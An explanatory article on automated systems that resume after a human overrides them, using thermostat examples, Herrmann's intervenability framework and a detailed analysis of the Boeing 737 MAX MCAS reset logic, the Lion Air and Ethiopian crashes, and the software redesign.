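# Automation that resumes after a human overrides it

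## What does it mean to override an automated system?

MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, is software on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner that pushes the nose down by moving a surface on the tail. A false reading from a single sensor activated it on two flights that crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. The pilots could stop it with a switch on the control wheel, but according to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020), releasing the switch reset the software, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

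The pilots' correction stopped the tail from moving, but only temporarily. The same thing can happen with a heating program, a driver-assistance system or an AI agent (an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps). A person overrides the machine, and some later event sets it going again. Sometimes the person causes that event without knowing it. How long an override lasts and what ends it are design decisions, which engineers have usually made long before anyone overrides the system.

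### Overriding and disengaging

In aviation, overriding an automated system is different from disengaging it. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014) is an advisory circular that describes how manufacturers can show that an autopilot or automatic throttle meets the rules. It defines an override as something a flight crew does "to prevent, oppose, or alter an operation" that the system is conducting, "without first disengaging that function". The function is still on during an override, so the pilot is pulling against an autopilot that is still flying, or moving thrust levers that a computer is still driving.

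The circular's glossary doesn't define "disengage" because it leaves out words used in their dictionary sense. To disengage a function is to take it out of operation. An amended text of the same circular, the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2016), treats disengagement as a serious event. Each pilot must have a quick-disengage control on the control wheel, and a light and a sound must follow any autopilot disengagement because a pilot has to take manual control at once. A pilot who only overrides the autopilot may let go two seconds later, and the rules require no special warning for that.

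An override can also disengage the system. Some autopilots switch off when a pilot pushes the controls hard enough and others stay on, and the circular allows for both. So "override" refers only to the person's action, whatever the machine does afterwards.

The 737 MAX had separate controls for overriding and disabling MCAS. The FAA says pilots can "override" MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel and "stop and disable" it with a pair of cutout switches on the center stand. The circular's definitions apply only to the rule on flight guidance systems, and it warns against applying them to other rules. MCAS is also not an autopilot, since it works while the pilot flies by hand. But the definition of an override also fits other automated systems. An override is a human action that opposes or alters what a system is doing without first switching it off.

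### How long an override can last

A heating thermostat might turn on the boiler whenever the living room falls below 19 °C. If someone in the house overrides it to keep the boiler off, the override can last for very different lengths of time, depending on the thermostat's design.

| The override lasts | On the thermostat | What lets the boiler fire again |
|---|---|---|
| while the person applies force | A spring-loaded button keeps the boiler off as long as a finger holds it in. | The finger leaves the button. |
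| for a set time | One press silences the boiler for two hours. | Two hours pass. |
| until the triggering condition clears | One press cancels the present demand for heat. | The room climbs above 19 °C without the boiler, on a sunny afternoon for instance. |
| until the next start | One press holds, but only in a memory that empties when the power fails. | The power comes back and the thermostat starts up with its usual program. |
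| until a person turns the function back on | A switch stays at "off" through cold nights and power cuts. | Someone moves the switch. |
| for good | Someone deletes the heating program or disconnects the boiler. | Nothing, short of a new installation. |

The right-hand column lists reset conditions. A reset condition is the event that makes a stopped or spent function able to act again. The function still needs its ordinary trigger. If the two hours run out while the room is at 22 °C, nothing happens, and nobody notices that the boiler is free to fire again. The FAA glossary describes a similar state in aviation, where a mode is "armed" when the intent to switch to it exists but the criteria for switching do not yet hold.

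An override is a pause if the system later resumes by itself. This happens when the system resumes because a button is released, a timer runs out, a condition clears or the system restarts. An override is a lasting stop if the system stays off until a person deliberately turns it on again. On this thermostat, only the off switch produces a lasting stop that the household can easily undo.

Overrides that end when a machine restarts are harder to classify, because a person may well have caused the restart. For example, someone who resets a tripped circuit breaker to get the lights back may also turn on heating that had been overridden. But starting a machine is a different decision from turning on one of its functions, so an override that lapses at the next start is still a pause, even if it looks like a lasting stop for months.

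The table does not rank overrides by how long they last. One that lasts only while someone holds the button can outlast a two-hour timer. In January the room may never reach 19 °C without the boiler, so a press that cancels "the present demand" could keep the house cold until spring, which presumably nobody intended. A reset condition also depends on the sensor that measures it. If a faulty thermometer's reading jumps above and below 19 °C, the condition "clears" every few seconds and the override has almost no effect.

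All of this fits a machine with three states. *Active* covers both heating and standing ready to heat.

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| active | a person overrides the function | paused |
| paused | the reset condition occurs | active |
| active or paused | a person disengages the function | off |
| off | a person turns the function on | active |

Only the step from paused to active can happen without anyone asking for it, and kinds of pause differ only in what triggers that step. For example, two otherwise identical boilers would behave quite differently if one resumed when its owner released a button and the other resumed after two hours.

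The table also shows how a loop can arise if the trigger still holds when the reset condition occurs. The function acts again at once, the person overrides it again, and the function alternates between active and paused until the trigger goes away, the person disengages the function, or the person gives up. If letting go of the control is itself the reset condition, as it was with MCAS, the person resets the function each time they finish a correction.

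A paused system can look the same from the outside as one that is off; a boiler, for example, is silent in both states. For autopilots, US aviation rules, as printed in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules, require an indication of the current mode, including armed modes, and do not accept the position of a switch as that indication. The FAA circular also warns that the crew may not expect an automatic return to an earlier or default mode, which it calls a mode reversion, because they did not request it. Most household devices and much software offer nothing comparable.

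### Intervention, emergency stop and reconfiguration

There is a reasonable case for letting automation resume by itself, despite the risks described so far. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) defines a good human intervention as a temporary change to an automated process, with the automation taking over again after a certain time or event. One of its everyday examples is the "party mode" of a heating system. The argument for an automatic return is that people forget. Someone who has to switch a function back on may fail to, as truck drivers sometimes do with an emergency brake assistant that has annoyed them, and so lose its protection without having chosen to give it up.

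Herrmann distinguishes intervention from emergency stops and reconfiguration. An emergency stop shuts the process down completely, and restarting it may be slow or expensive. People therefore hesitate to press the button, let a process run that they would rather have interrupted, or improvise a way around it. An intervention leaves the system working in the background, so either the person or the system can resume at once. A reconfiguration permanently changes the system itself.

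An office coffee machine illustrates the difference between intervention and reconfiguration. It has a knob that adds water or coffee powder beyond the preset amount. Turning the knob is an intervention if it changes only one cup, and a reconfiguration if the machine keeps the new amount for later cups. Limiting the change to one cup lets the other people who share the machine get the coffee they expect. In Herrmann's view, a properly designed interface would let the drinker apply the change to just this cup or to all cups from now on. If nearly everyone adds water, someone should change the preset.

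In the terms used above, Herrmann's intervention is a pause, and an emergency stop is a lasting stop that takes some effort to undo. Reconfiguration does not fit neatly on the thermostat's scale, because lowering the threshold from 19 °C to 17 °C leaves the function active but changes what it does. Yet reconfiguration is often what the person pressing the button wanted, and a device that offers only "pause" and "off" gives them no way to choose it.

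Herrmann also sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they demand. The levels apply to machines under continuous control, such as cars, and to systems that decide case by case, such as warehouse software that orders goods. The least demanding intervention is to interrupt and wait, as when a driver halts automatic parking until a group of children has passed, or a manager holds back a single order until a storm is over. Temporarily taking over the detailed control, say through a construction site, takes more effort, as does changing a rule or threshold for the occasion. Changes made as an experiment, to see how the system responds, are more demanding still, as are changes whose results will show only later, such as cutting back the garden watering for some days. The most demanding interventions affect several processes at once, such as delaying the energy-hungry appliances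 in a smart home until the sun comes out.

Herrmann derived these levels from action regulation theory, a psychological account of how people set goals, plan and monitor what they do, but did not test them on users. Testing would be hard for now because no one has built a complete interface of this kind, and because people intervene in response to rare problems that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. The levels are useful vocabulary, but they are not evidence that people cope better with systems that resume by themselves.

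It also assumes that the automation is usually right, and wrong only in this instance. Herrmann acknowledges this, saying that intervention should be the exception and that when people keep making the same correction, the system needs reconfiguring, so it should keep a record of interventions. That is sound advice for an office or a warehouse, where someone can look at the record next week. But a pilot whose airplane has a broken sensor makes the same correction repeatedly within minutes, and nobody on board can rewrite the software.

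Herrmann suggests that the designer may let the system end an intervention that seems to be leading into danger. The reset condition is then the system's own estimate of danger. This could save the person from a mistake if the estimate is right, but if the person intervened because they disagreed with that estimate, the override fails when they need it.

### Pitch, trim and the limits of the elevator

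The harm an automated system does by resuming after an override depends partly on the lasting effects each time it resumes. A boiler that fires again warms the room a little, and pressing the button again works as well as before. Resuming can do more harm when the system controls an airplane's tail, but explaining why requires a few flight terms.

Pitch is how far the nose points up or down. The pilot controls it with the elevator, a hinged surface along the rear edge of the small horizontal wing at the tail. According to *Flight Controls*, a chapter of the FAA's handbook for pilots, pulling the control column back tilts the elevator's rear edge up. The air then pushes the tail down, and the airplane pivots about its center of gravity, raising the nose. Pushing the column forward does the reverse.

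The small horizontal wing is the horizontal stabilizer. The reference article *Trimmable Horizontal Stabiliser* explains that on most airliners it moves too. The column moves the elevators, while the trim system tilts the whole stabilizer. Trim is the stabilizer adjustment that sets the pitch an airplane holds with no force on the controls. Without it, a pilot would have to push or pull for much of the flight, because the airplane's balance shifts with speed, load and fuel. An airplane is out of trim when the pilot has to keep pushing or pulling to hold the nose where it should be.

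Angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It is easy to confuse with pitch, but an airplane with a level nose can still have a high angle of attack if it is sinking fast, because the air then meets the wing from below. If the angle grows too large, the airflow separates from the wing's upper surface and the wing loses much of its lift. This is called a stall, and pilots recover from it by lowering the nose. An airplane that wrongly registers a high angle of attack may therefore push its nose down when it doesn't need to.

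The elevator can correct a badly set stabilizer, but only up to a point. Suppose the stabilizer has moved *s* degrees from its trimmed position in the nose-down direction, and the pilot answers with *e* degrees of elevator. Write *a* for the pitching effect of one degree of stabilizer and *b* for that of one degree of elevator. To a first approximation, the nose holds steady only if

*b* × *e* = *a* × *s*

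The whole stabilizer moves, while the elevator is only part of the tail, so *a* is larger than *b*. If *a* were twice as large, it would take eight degrees of elevator to offset four degrees of stabilizer. But the elevator has a mechanical limit, and once *s* is greater than (*b*/*a*) times that limit, the nose will go down even if the pilot holds the column all the way back. The pilot may run out of strength before the column reaches the end of its travel, because the controls get heavier as airspeed rises, and an airplane gains speed when its nose is down.

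Repeated commands can gradually use up this margin. If each of the pilot's corrections does not fully reverse the machine's last command, the stabilizer moves further out of trim each time, and the elevator has less remaining travel to compensate. According to the FAA review, multiple MCAS commands put the stabilizer so far out of trim that the crew could not counter it with the elevator alone.

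## Why did MCAS return after each pilot correction?

MCAS kept returning because the pilots' corrections reset it. If they had not used the trim switches, a sensor reading that stayed too high would have produced only one nose-down command.

Boeing added MCAS to change how the 737 MAX felt to the pilot. The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, the Next Generation (NG). According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack was already high. Certification rules do not allow the control column to become easier to pull as an airplane approaches a stall, so Boeing had MCAS move the stabilizer to push the nose down, which made the column harder to pull. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like the NG that pilots would need no simulator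 training to switch.

### The reset logic

MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. (Flaps are the panels that extend from the back of the wing for takeoff and landing.) The airplane has two flight control computers, which take turns at being in charge from one flight to the next. The computer in charge read only the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side, so one bad sensor was enough. The original logic worked like this:

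1. The sensor reading rises above a threshold, which depends on the airplane's speed.
2. MCAS moves the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. The size of the command depends on the reading and the speed, with a maximum of 2.5 degrees at low speed and about 0.65 at high speed. A full low-speed command takes a little over nine seconds.
3. If the reading then falls far enough, MCAS moves the stabilizer back to where it was and is ready to act again.
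4. If a pilot presses the trim switch on the control wheel, the command stops and the stabilizer moves the way the pilot wants.
5. The pilot releases the switch. If the reading is still high five seconds later, MCAS gives a new command, as in step 2.

When the sensor works, the nose comes down, the angle of attack falls, and MCAS undoes its own command, which normally ends the sequence at step 3. If the sensor always reads high, the sequence never reaches step 3, and MCAS can act again only through steps 4 and 5. Each override therefore lasted until five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

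According to the FAA review, a trim input "of any duration" reset the software, so a one-second press reset it just as a press long enough to put the airplane back in trim did. Boeing had assumed that pilots who used the trim switches would keep pressing until the airplane was fully in trim again. If they always did, releasing the switch would be a reasonable sign that the correction was complete.

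Each MCAS command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from its current position, adding to any earlier movement the pilot had not reversed.

Pilots also lost a safeguard they had on earlier 737s. On those airplanes, pulling the column back cuts off any command that moves the stabilizer nose-down, so a pilot's natural reaction to an unwanted nose-down movement also stops it. MCAS had to be able to move the stabilizer nose-down while the pilot was pulling, because pilots pull back on the way into a stall. Boeing therefore disabled the cutoff whenever MCAS was active. Pulling the column still moved the elevator, but it no longer stopped MCAS from moving the stabilizer.

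### How partial corrections add up

The pilots' trim was also slower than MCAS. Electric trim runs at a fast rate when the flaps are out and a slow one when they are up, but MCAS used a fast rate even though it acted only with the flaps up. According to flight recorder data from Lion Air 610, which crashed in Indonesia, the captain at one point trimmed nose-up for eight seconds in total, moving the stabilizer from 4.67 to 6.27 units on the cockpit scale, where one unit is one degree. That is 0.2 degrees per second, about three-quarters of MCAS's rate.

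Suppose MCAS runs for *m* seconds in each cycle and the pilot then trims back for *t* seconds. After *n* cycles, the stabilizer is out of trim by

*n* × (0.27*m* − 0.2*t*) degrees.

The stabilizer returns to its original position only if the pilot trims back for 1.35 times as long as MCAS moved it. To undo a full MCAS command of 2.5 degrees, the pilot has to hold the trim switch for 12.5 seconds.

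Suppose a pilot lets each command finish and then trims back for eight seconds, which is a long time to hold a switch. The airplane starts in trim at 5.5 units. Lower numbers mean more nose-down, and zero is the end of the stabilizer's travel.

| Cycle | Stabilizer after MCAS | Stabilizer after the pilot's correction | Still out of trim by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 units | 4.6 units | 0.9 degrees |
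| 2 | 2.1 units | 3.7 units | 1.8 degrees |
| 3 | 1.2 units | 2.8 units | 2.7 degrees |
| 4 | 0.3 units | 1.9 units | 3.6 degrees |

Although this pilot reverses almost two-thirds of every command, the stabilizer is nearly at its nose-down limit about 76 seconds after MCAS first acts. The example ignores that the commands get smaller as the airplane speeds up and the air loads on the tail change. With those effects included, the stabilizer would still move toward the limit, even if the pilot wasn't careless.

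MCAS is much easier to counter if the pilot interrupts it early. If the pilot presses the trim switch after three seconds of MCAS, holding it for four seconds is enough to undo the movement. A pilot who does this every time can keep flying, but has to repeat the correction until they extend the flaps, switch off the trim motor or land.

### The flight before the accident

On October 28, 2018, Lion Air mechanics in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a 737 MAX. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement, which read about 21 degrees too high. The airplane left for Jakarta that evening with 182 passengers.

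The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, went off just after takeoff and continued for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. The captain compared the instruments, decided that the left ones were wrong, and gave control to the first officer. After the flaps were up, the airplane began to trim itself nose-down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat noticed that the airplane was diving. After three automatic trim movements, the first officer said that the column was too heavy to hold back.

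The captain recognized that the stabilizer was moving by itself and treated it as a runaway stabilizer, a failure for which 737 pilots memorize a procedure. As the NTSB describes it, the pilot holds the column firmly, disengages the autopilot and automatic throttle, sets the two stabilizer trim cutout switches to "cutout", and trims by hand. The switches cut power to the motor that moves the stabilizer. The pilot then trims with a large wheel beside the seat, and the wheel is mechanically connected to the tail.

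This worked. A few minutes later the captain set the switches back to normal, perhaps to see whether the problem had gone, and the nose-down trimming resumed almost immediately. He cut power to the trim motor again, and the crew trimmed by hand with the wheel for the rest of the flight to Jakarta. They had never heard of MCAS, which neither their manuals nor their training mentioned.

MCAS stayed disengaged until after landing, when the switches went back to their normal position. The captain wrote in the maintenance log that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light had come on, but he did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches, so the mechanics in Jakarta and the next crew did not have that information. Investigators counted the omission among the causes of the next day's crash, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, a database that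 reproduces their conclusions.

The captain also reported to the airline's safety department that the speed trim system, which includes MCAS, was "running to the wrong direction". The department acknowledged the report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the airplane crashed into the sea.

### Lion Air 610

The airplane took off from Jakarta at about 6:20 a.m. on October 29 with a different crew and the same sensor. The captain's stick shaker went off at once, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. About two minutes later the flaps were up, and MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for ten seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain pulled on the column within two seconds but didn't use the trim switch until the command had ended.

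The captain then asked for the flaps to go out again, which happened to stop MCAS. The airplane was easier to fly for more than two minutes. Then the flaps went back up, with no discussion on the cockpit voice recorder, and MCAS started again.

Over the next five minutes and twenty seconds, MCAS activated 21 times. The captain stopped most of these commands after three to seven seconds and trimmed back for about as long or longer, which kept the stabilizer above 5 units most of the time. These corrections were close to what the formula requires.

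Nobody opened the runaway stabilizer checklist. The first officer was looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist instead. Finding it took a while, and reading it aloud between radio calls took minutes more. Air traffic controllers, who knew only that the flight had a "flight control problem", told it to change heading eight times.

With the airplane at about 5,900 feet by the first officer's altimeter, the captain asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning the constant trimming. Investigators could not determine why. The captain may not have been aware of how much trimming it took, or may have thought that any pilot would notice. This is what the flight recorder shows for the last minute:

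| Time before the recording ends | MCAS runs for | Stabilizer afterwards | First officer then trims nose-up for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 seconds | 8 seconds | 3.4 units | 1 second |
| 39 seconds | 3 seconds | 2.9 units | 5 seconds, in two presses |
| 27 seconds | 8 seconds | 1.3 units | 2 seconds |
| 11 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.3 units | 2 seconds |
| 1 second | until the end | not recorded | no input |

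MCAS ran for 24 seconds in all, while the first officer trimmed for 10 seconds and at a slower rate. The first officer was also pulling on the column, with 65 pounds of force after the second command, 82 after the third and 93 after the fourth. US certification rules assume that a pilot can pull 75 pounds with both hands for a short time. The first officer twice called out that the airplane was flying down, and the captain, who was talking to a controller, replied that it was OK. Near the end, the airplane was falling at more than 10,000 feet per minute.

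Published counts of the activations differ. The NTSB gives "more than 20" over six minutes. This is consistent with the recorder, which shows 26 in just under six and a half minutes, between the last flap retraction and the end of the flight. Including the ten-second command earlier in the flight brings the total to 27. A second long nose-down movement came soon after that command, but the flaps were partly out by then, so another automatic trim function may have caused it. Fortune (2018) reported a few weeks after the crash that the trim system had moved more than 30 times, but that figure covers the whole flight and seems to include movements unrelated to MCAS.

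### Ethiopian 302 and the cutout switches

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring 737 MAX crews to use a revised runaway stabilizer procedure under certain conditions. So when Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on March 10, 2019, its pilots had guidance that the Lion Air crews had lacked.

The left angle-of-attack sensor failed shortly after takeoff, and its reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the one on the right. The stick shaker went off, and the speed and altitude readings disagreed, as on the Lion Air flights. Once the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down for nine seconds. According to the NTSB, the captain began trimming back three seconds after the movement ended but undid only part of it. Five seconds after the captain stopped trimming, MCAS gave a second command.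 The captain reversed all of that one, but part of the first command remained, so the airplane was still out of trim.

The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and moved them, following the procedure. MCAS gave a third command, which had no effect because the motor had no power. MCAS gave four commands in total, and *Ethiopia Ministry of Transport releases report on Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX*, an article from the aviation analysis firm CAPA, notes that not all of them moved the stabilizer.

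The switches had stopped MCAS, but they had also left the stabilizer stuck in a nose-down position. The pilots had to keep pulling to stay level, without electric trim to relieve the force. They could trim only by turning a wheel by hand, which was hard because the airplane's high speed increased the air loads on the tail. The crew tried, but it didn't work.

The recorder shows two very short nose-up trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact. The stabilizer moved with them, so the cutout switches were probably back in their normal position. Presumably the pilots wanted their electric trim back, but turning it on also turned MCAS on, and the sensor reading was still high. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS gave its fourth command and the nose went down. The airplane hit the ground 28 nautical miles southeast of the airport, according to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation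 Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019).

Holding the trim switch for a few more seconds might have made a difference, though nobody can know. The stabilizer would have ended up closer to trim, and the pilots could have cut power to the stabilizer motor again during the five-second pause, but only if they had known about the pause.

On the NG, one cutout switch cut off the pilots' electric trim and the other cut off the automatic trim, so a crew could in principle disable the automation and keep their own switches. On the MAX, either switch cuts power to the motor for both. *Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302*, a reference article on the accident, also describes the change. The NG's arrangement would not have saved a crew that followed the checklist exactly, since the checklist has pilots move both switches. But the MAX removed an option that a crew who understood the problem could have used.

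On the MAX, the cutout switches disabled the electric trim switch, which the pilots most needed to undo what MCAS had already done. The best sequence, though easier to recognize on paper than in flight, was to use the trim switch until the airplane was in trim and then use the cutout switches.

### "No worse than" a single activation

Boeing told the accident investigators that its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated mistaken MCAS activations during development and judged them "no worse than" a single one. They reasoned that the pilots would trim out each command before the next one came.

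The conclusion would follow if the pilot fully reversed every MCAS command. In the formula above, a pilot who always trims for 1.35 times as long as MCAS has run starts every cycle from zero, so the twentieth activation is mechanically the same as the first. But if the pilot leaves some of each command in place, each activation starts from a worse position than the one before. The reasoning also ignores how pilots are affected by having to make the same urgent correction every fifteen seconds while trying to read a checklist.

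Boeing first assessed MCAS failures in 2012, when the software could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. It classified a mistaken activation as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and means that the failure could noticeably reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit at low speed to 2.5 degrees but kept the classification. Because the hazard was only "major", Boeing did not have to do the more detailed analyses that trace how single faults spread through a system. Those analyses might have drawn attention to MCAS's dependence on one sensor.

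Accounts of the testing differ. The NTSB, citing Boeing, reports that pilots reassessed the change in a motion simulator. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the Indonesian investigators concluded that nobody had simulated the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations. They argued that Boeing should have reconsidered the effects of repeated activation, since pilots' workload grows when they don't trim enough.

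The two bodies also agree that Boeing's simulator tests were incomplete. Boeing moved the stabilizer the way MCAS would and watched how pilots responded, but did not simulate the fault that might cause that movement. The test pilots therefore dealt with a moving stabilizer and a heavier column, but not with the stick shaker, disagreeing airspeed readings and altitude warning that the bad sensor also produced on all three real flights.

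Boeing took its assumptions about pilots from FAA guidance and used them for all its airplanes. It assumed that pilots would easily recognize a movement they had not commanded, could counter it with the column without unusual skill or strength, and would immediately trim away the extra force. Under the guidance, such forces "are not considered to exist for any significant duration". The guidance also allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond within three seconds, by which time MCAS would have moved the stabilizer only 0.8 degrees.

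The pilots responded quickly, but by pulling on the control column. On the first activation, the Lion Air 610 captain pulled within two seconds but took ten to trim. On the second long stabilizer movement, he took eight seconds to trim. The previous day's crew trimmed faster, after two to three seconds, but neither crew consistently trimmed away all of the force. They noticed that the column was heavy, and pilots respond to a heavy column by pulling. They are hard to blame for this, especially because pulling would have stopped the stabilizer on an older 737.

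In December 2018, investigators, regulators, Boeing and Lion Air recreated the flights in Boeing's engineering simulator. The airplane stayed controllable as long as the pilots countered each activation with the trim switches. When they pressed the switches only briefly, the trim error built up until they could no longer hold altitude by pulling on the column. After two full MCAS commands without opposing trim, one participant described the column as "too heavy". In flight, a single tap of the switch after the first command was enough for MCAS to issue the second.

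### Should the crews have used the cutout switches sooner?

The case against the pilots is fairly strong. To follow the runaway stabilizer procedure, pilots need to notice that the stabilizer is moving when it shouldn't, even if they don't know what MCAS is. The trim wheels in the cockpit turn visibly whenever the stabilizer moves. The October 28 crew flew the same airplane with the same fault, also without knowing about MCAS, and landed safely. The next day's crew had more than six minutes after the second flap retraction and never tried the stabilizer trim cutout switches. Investigators partly faulted them. In the conclusions that the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces, investigators found that poor manual flying, checklist work and communication all contributed, and that instructors had noted the same weaknesses in training.

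The dispute over Ethiopian 302 was more bitter. When Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, the US and French agencies objected that it left out their comments. The NTSB (2023) repeated that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance. *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, on the trade site AviationPros, says the Americans objected to factual errors that shifted blame from the airline and its pilots onto Boeing. But Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator quoted in the article, had "no doubt" that MCAS played a major role and thought Boeing deserved the criticism it got.

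In 2019, the NTSB answered the argument about the switches by describing what the pilots could see. The fault that set off MCAS also set off several alarms, most of which indicated a stall or bad airspeed data. Faced with this combination, neither accident crew carried out the runaway stabilizer procedure at the first automatic movement. The crews of three flights with much the same fault each reacted differently, and none of their reactions matched the assumptions behind the safety assessment.

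MCAS also didn't look much like a runaway stabilizer. Boeing had expected pilots to recognize "continuous" unintended movement of the stabilizer, but this movement stopped whenever the pilot pressed the trim switch and didn't resume for five seconds, so each correction seemed to work. The speed trim system also routinely moves the stabilizer on normal flights, so a turning trim wheel is not alarming in itself. The training for pilots moving from the NG to the MAX did not review the runaway procedure. The Indonesian investigators, quoted by AirlineRatings, wrote of "aircraft and flight crew interactions which the flight crew did not understand".

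The successful crew also had some advantages. They knew before takeoff that mechanics had just replaced the sensor, and they had a third pilot in the cockpit who was free to watch what the airplane was doing. Even so, they found the right response only after three automatic movements and after the first officer could barely hold the column. Their difficulty suggests that the design should not have depended on every crew finding that response in time.

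The argument also fits Ethiopian 302 badly, because those pilots did use the switches. They can be criticized for not trimming further first, flying too fast, or turning the power back on, and some of that criticism is probably right, but it is different from saying that they failed to follow the procedure. The FAA eventually required that safe flight after a stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure, and Boeing changed the software so that MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high.

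## What did the redesign of MCAS change?

The redesigned MCAS still resumes after a pilot overrides it. The FAA, which approved the new software in November 2020, wrote in its review that pilots can pause MCAS with the trim switches but that it "will resume after the switches are released". The redesign changed how much MCAS can do after it resumes and what allows it to start a new command.

### One command, however often the pilot interrupts it

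In the original software, releasing the trim switch was the reset condition, so each release allowed another full command. The new logic works like this:

1. With the flaps up and a pilot flying by hand, the angle of attack rises from below the threshold to above it. MCAS starts one command, which can still be as large as 2.5 degrees at low speed.
2. If the pilot presses the trim switch, MCAS stops and the stabilizer moves the way the pilot wants.
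3. When the pilot releases the switch, MCAS can continue, but only with what remains of the original command.
4. When the angle of attack has fallen far enough below the threshold, MCAS reverses its own movement and resets. Only then can it start a new command.

The FAA's more detailed description adds that MCAS continues in the third step only if the angle of attack is still high and increasing. Boeing also removed the five-second wait, because releasing the switch no longer resets MCAS. MCAS may therefore resume sooner than before, but with less trim left to apply.

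Suppose a pilot interrupts a 2.5-degree command after three seconds. MCAS has used 0.81 degrees, so it has at most 1.69 left, and further interruptions do not add to that. If the pilot trims nose-up for *T* seconds in total, at the 0.2 degrees per second recorded on Lion Air 610, the stabilizer can end up no further nose-down from where it started than

2.5 − 0.2*T* degrees.

The error no longer grows with the number of cycles, as it did under the old logic. Pilots can now undo a full command with 12.5 seconds of trimming in total, whether in one press or ten. In the last minute of Lion Air 610, the first officer trimmed for a total of 10 seconds. Under the new logic, this would have left the stabilizer at most about half a degree below its position when the first officer took over.

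The new software also preserves the pilot's trim when MCAS reverses its own stabilizer movement. Suppose the stabilizer is at 5.5 units, MCAS moves it to 4.5, the pilot trims it back to 5.0, and MCAS resumes and moves it to 4.2. When the angle of attack falls, MCAS reverses only the 0.8 units it commanded after the pilot's last input, which returns the stabilizer to the pilot's setting of 5.0.

### Checking the sensors and limiting the movement

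Each flight control computer now reads both angle-of-attack sensors. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set period with the flaps up, the software disables the whole speed trim system, including MCAS, for the rest of the flight. Warning lights alert the crew, and the airplane may not carry passengers again until mechanics have repaired it. The pilot's trim switch does not trigger this lasting shutdown.

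Boeing set the limit at 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' tolerances and for normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. A separate message that the sensors disagree appears only above 10 degrees, because the readings can differ more at low speed. If the readings differed by between 5.5 and 10 degrees, the crew would learn that MCAS was off only from the speed trim warning.

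Smaller disagreements between the sensors still matter because the reset condition depends on the reading. A signal that kept crossing the threshold could start one high-angle event after another. The software therefore uses the median of the two current readings and its own previous result. If one sensor reads a steady 4 degrees while the other swings between 2 and 8, the result stays at 4.

Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the stabilizer in total if it activates repeatedly. The software compares the stabilizer's position with where it was when MCAS first activated. If the difference reaches a limit, the software disables MCAS and speed trim for the rest of the flight. Boeing set the limit so that pilots can keep the airplane level with the control column alone, without using the trim or cutout switches. The FAA does not expect the limit to be reached, given the other changes.

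Each computer now checks the other's trim commands. If they disagree for a total of one second, the computer that detects the problem takes over and blocks the other's commands.

### The Lion Air fault under the new logic

Adding each change separately to the original software shows which ones would have broken the cycle on Lion Air 610, whose sensor read 21 degrees too high.

| Change made alone | Effect with the Lion Air sensor | Does it break the cycle? |
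|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sensors | The difference is nearly four times the limit, so MCAS shuts down soon after the flaps retract. | Yes |
| One command per high-angle event | The reading never falls below the threshold, so MCAS cannot reset. | Yes |
| Limit on total movement | The captain's corrections probably keep the stabilizer within the limit, so MCAS keeps returning. It shuts down when the first officer's corrections fall too far short. | Only late in the flight |
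| Return to the pilot's trim | This happens only after the reading falls, which it never does. | No |
| Computers checking each other | Both computers use the same bad reading and agree on the command. | No |

The second change might have prevented even the first command. This change requires the reading to rise past the MCAS threshold after the flaps are up, but the captain's stick shaker had gone off before the flaps were up. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the order requiring the repairs, MCAS has a lower threshold than the stick shaker, so the reading was probably above the MCAS threshold already.

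Either of the first two changes would have been enough to handle this fault, but they protect against different failures. Comparing the sensors would not help if both were wrong by similar amounts. MCAS could still activate in that unlikely case, but only once, and the FAA found that pilots could control the airplane with the column, the trim switches or both.

MCAS can also run on one sensor. If the airplane detects a failure in a sensor's electrical circuit, it ignores that sensor and lets MCAS use the other. Several commenters, including Turkey's aviation authority, wanted MCAS to shut down in that case. The FAA replied that a second, undetected failure on the same flight was extremely improbable and would cause only one activation. That answer is reasonable only because the reset condition changed.

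These changes would not have silenced the false stall warning or corrected the airspeed and altitude readings, so Boeing and the FAA also tested how crews handled the fault and its alarms together. Four airline crews each flew at least four of seven failure scenarios in a simulator. In one scenario a sensor was off by 40 degrees, and in another a sensor's vane broke off during takeoff. Four crews is a small sample, but pilots from several countries took part in a separate evaluation of the procedures and training.

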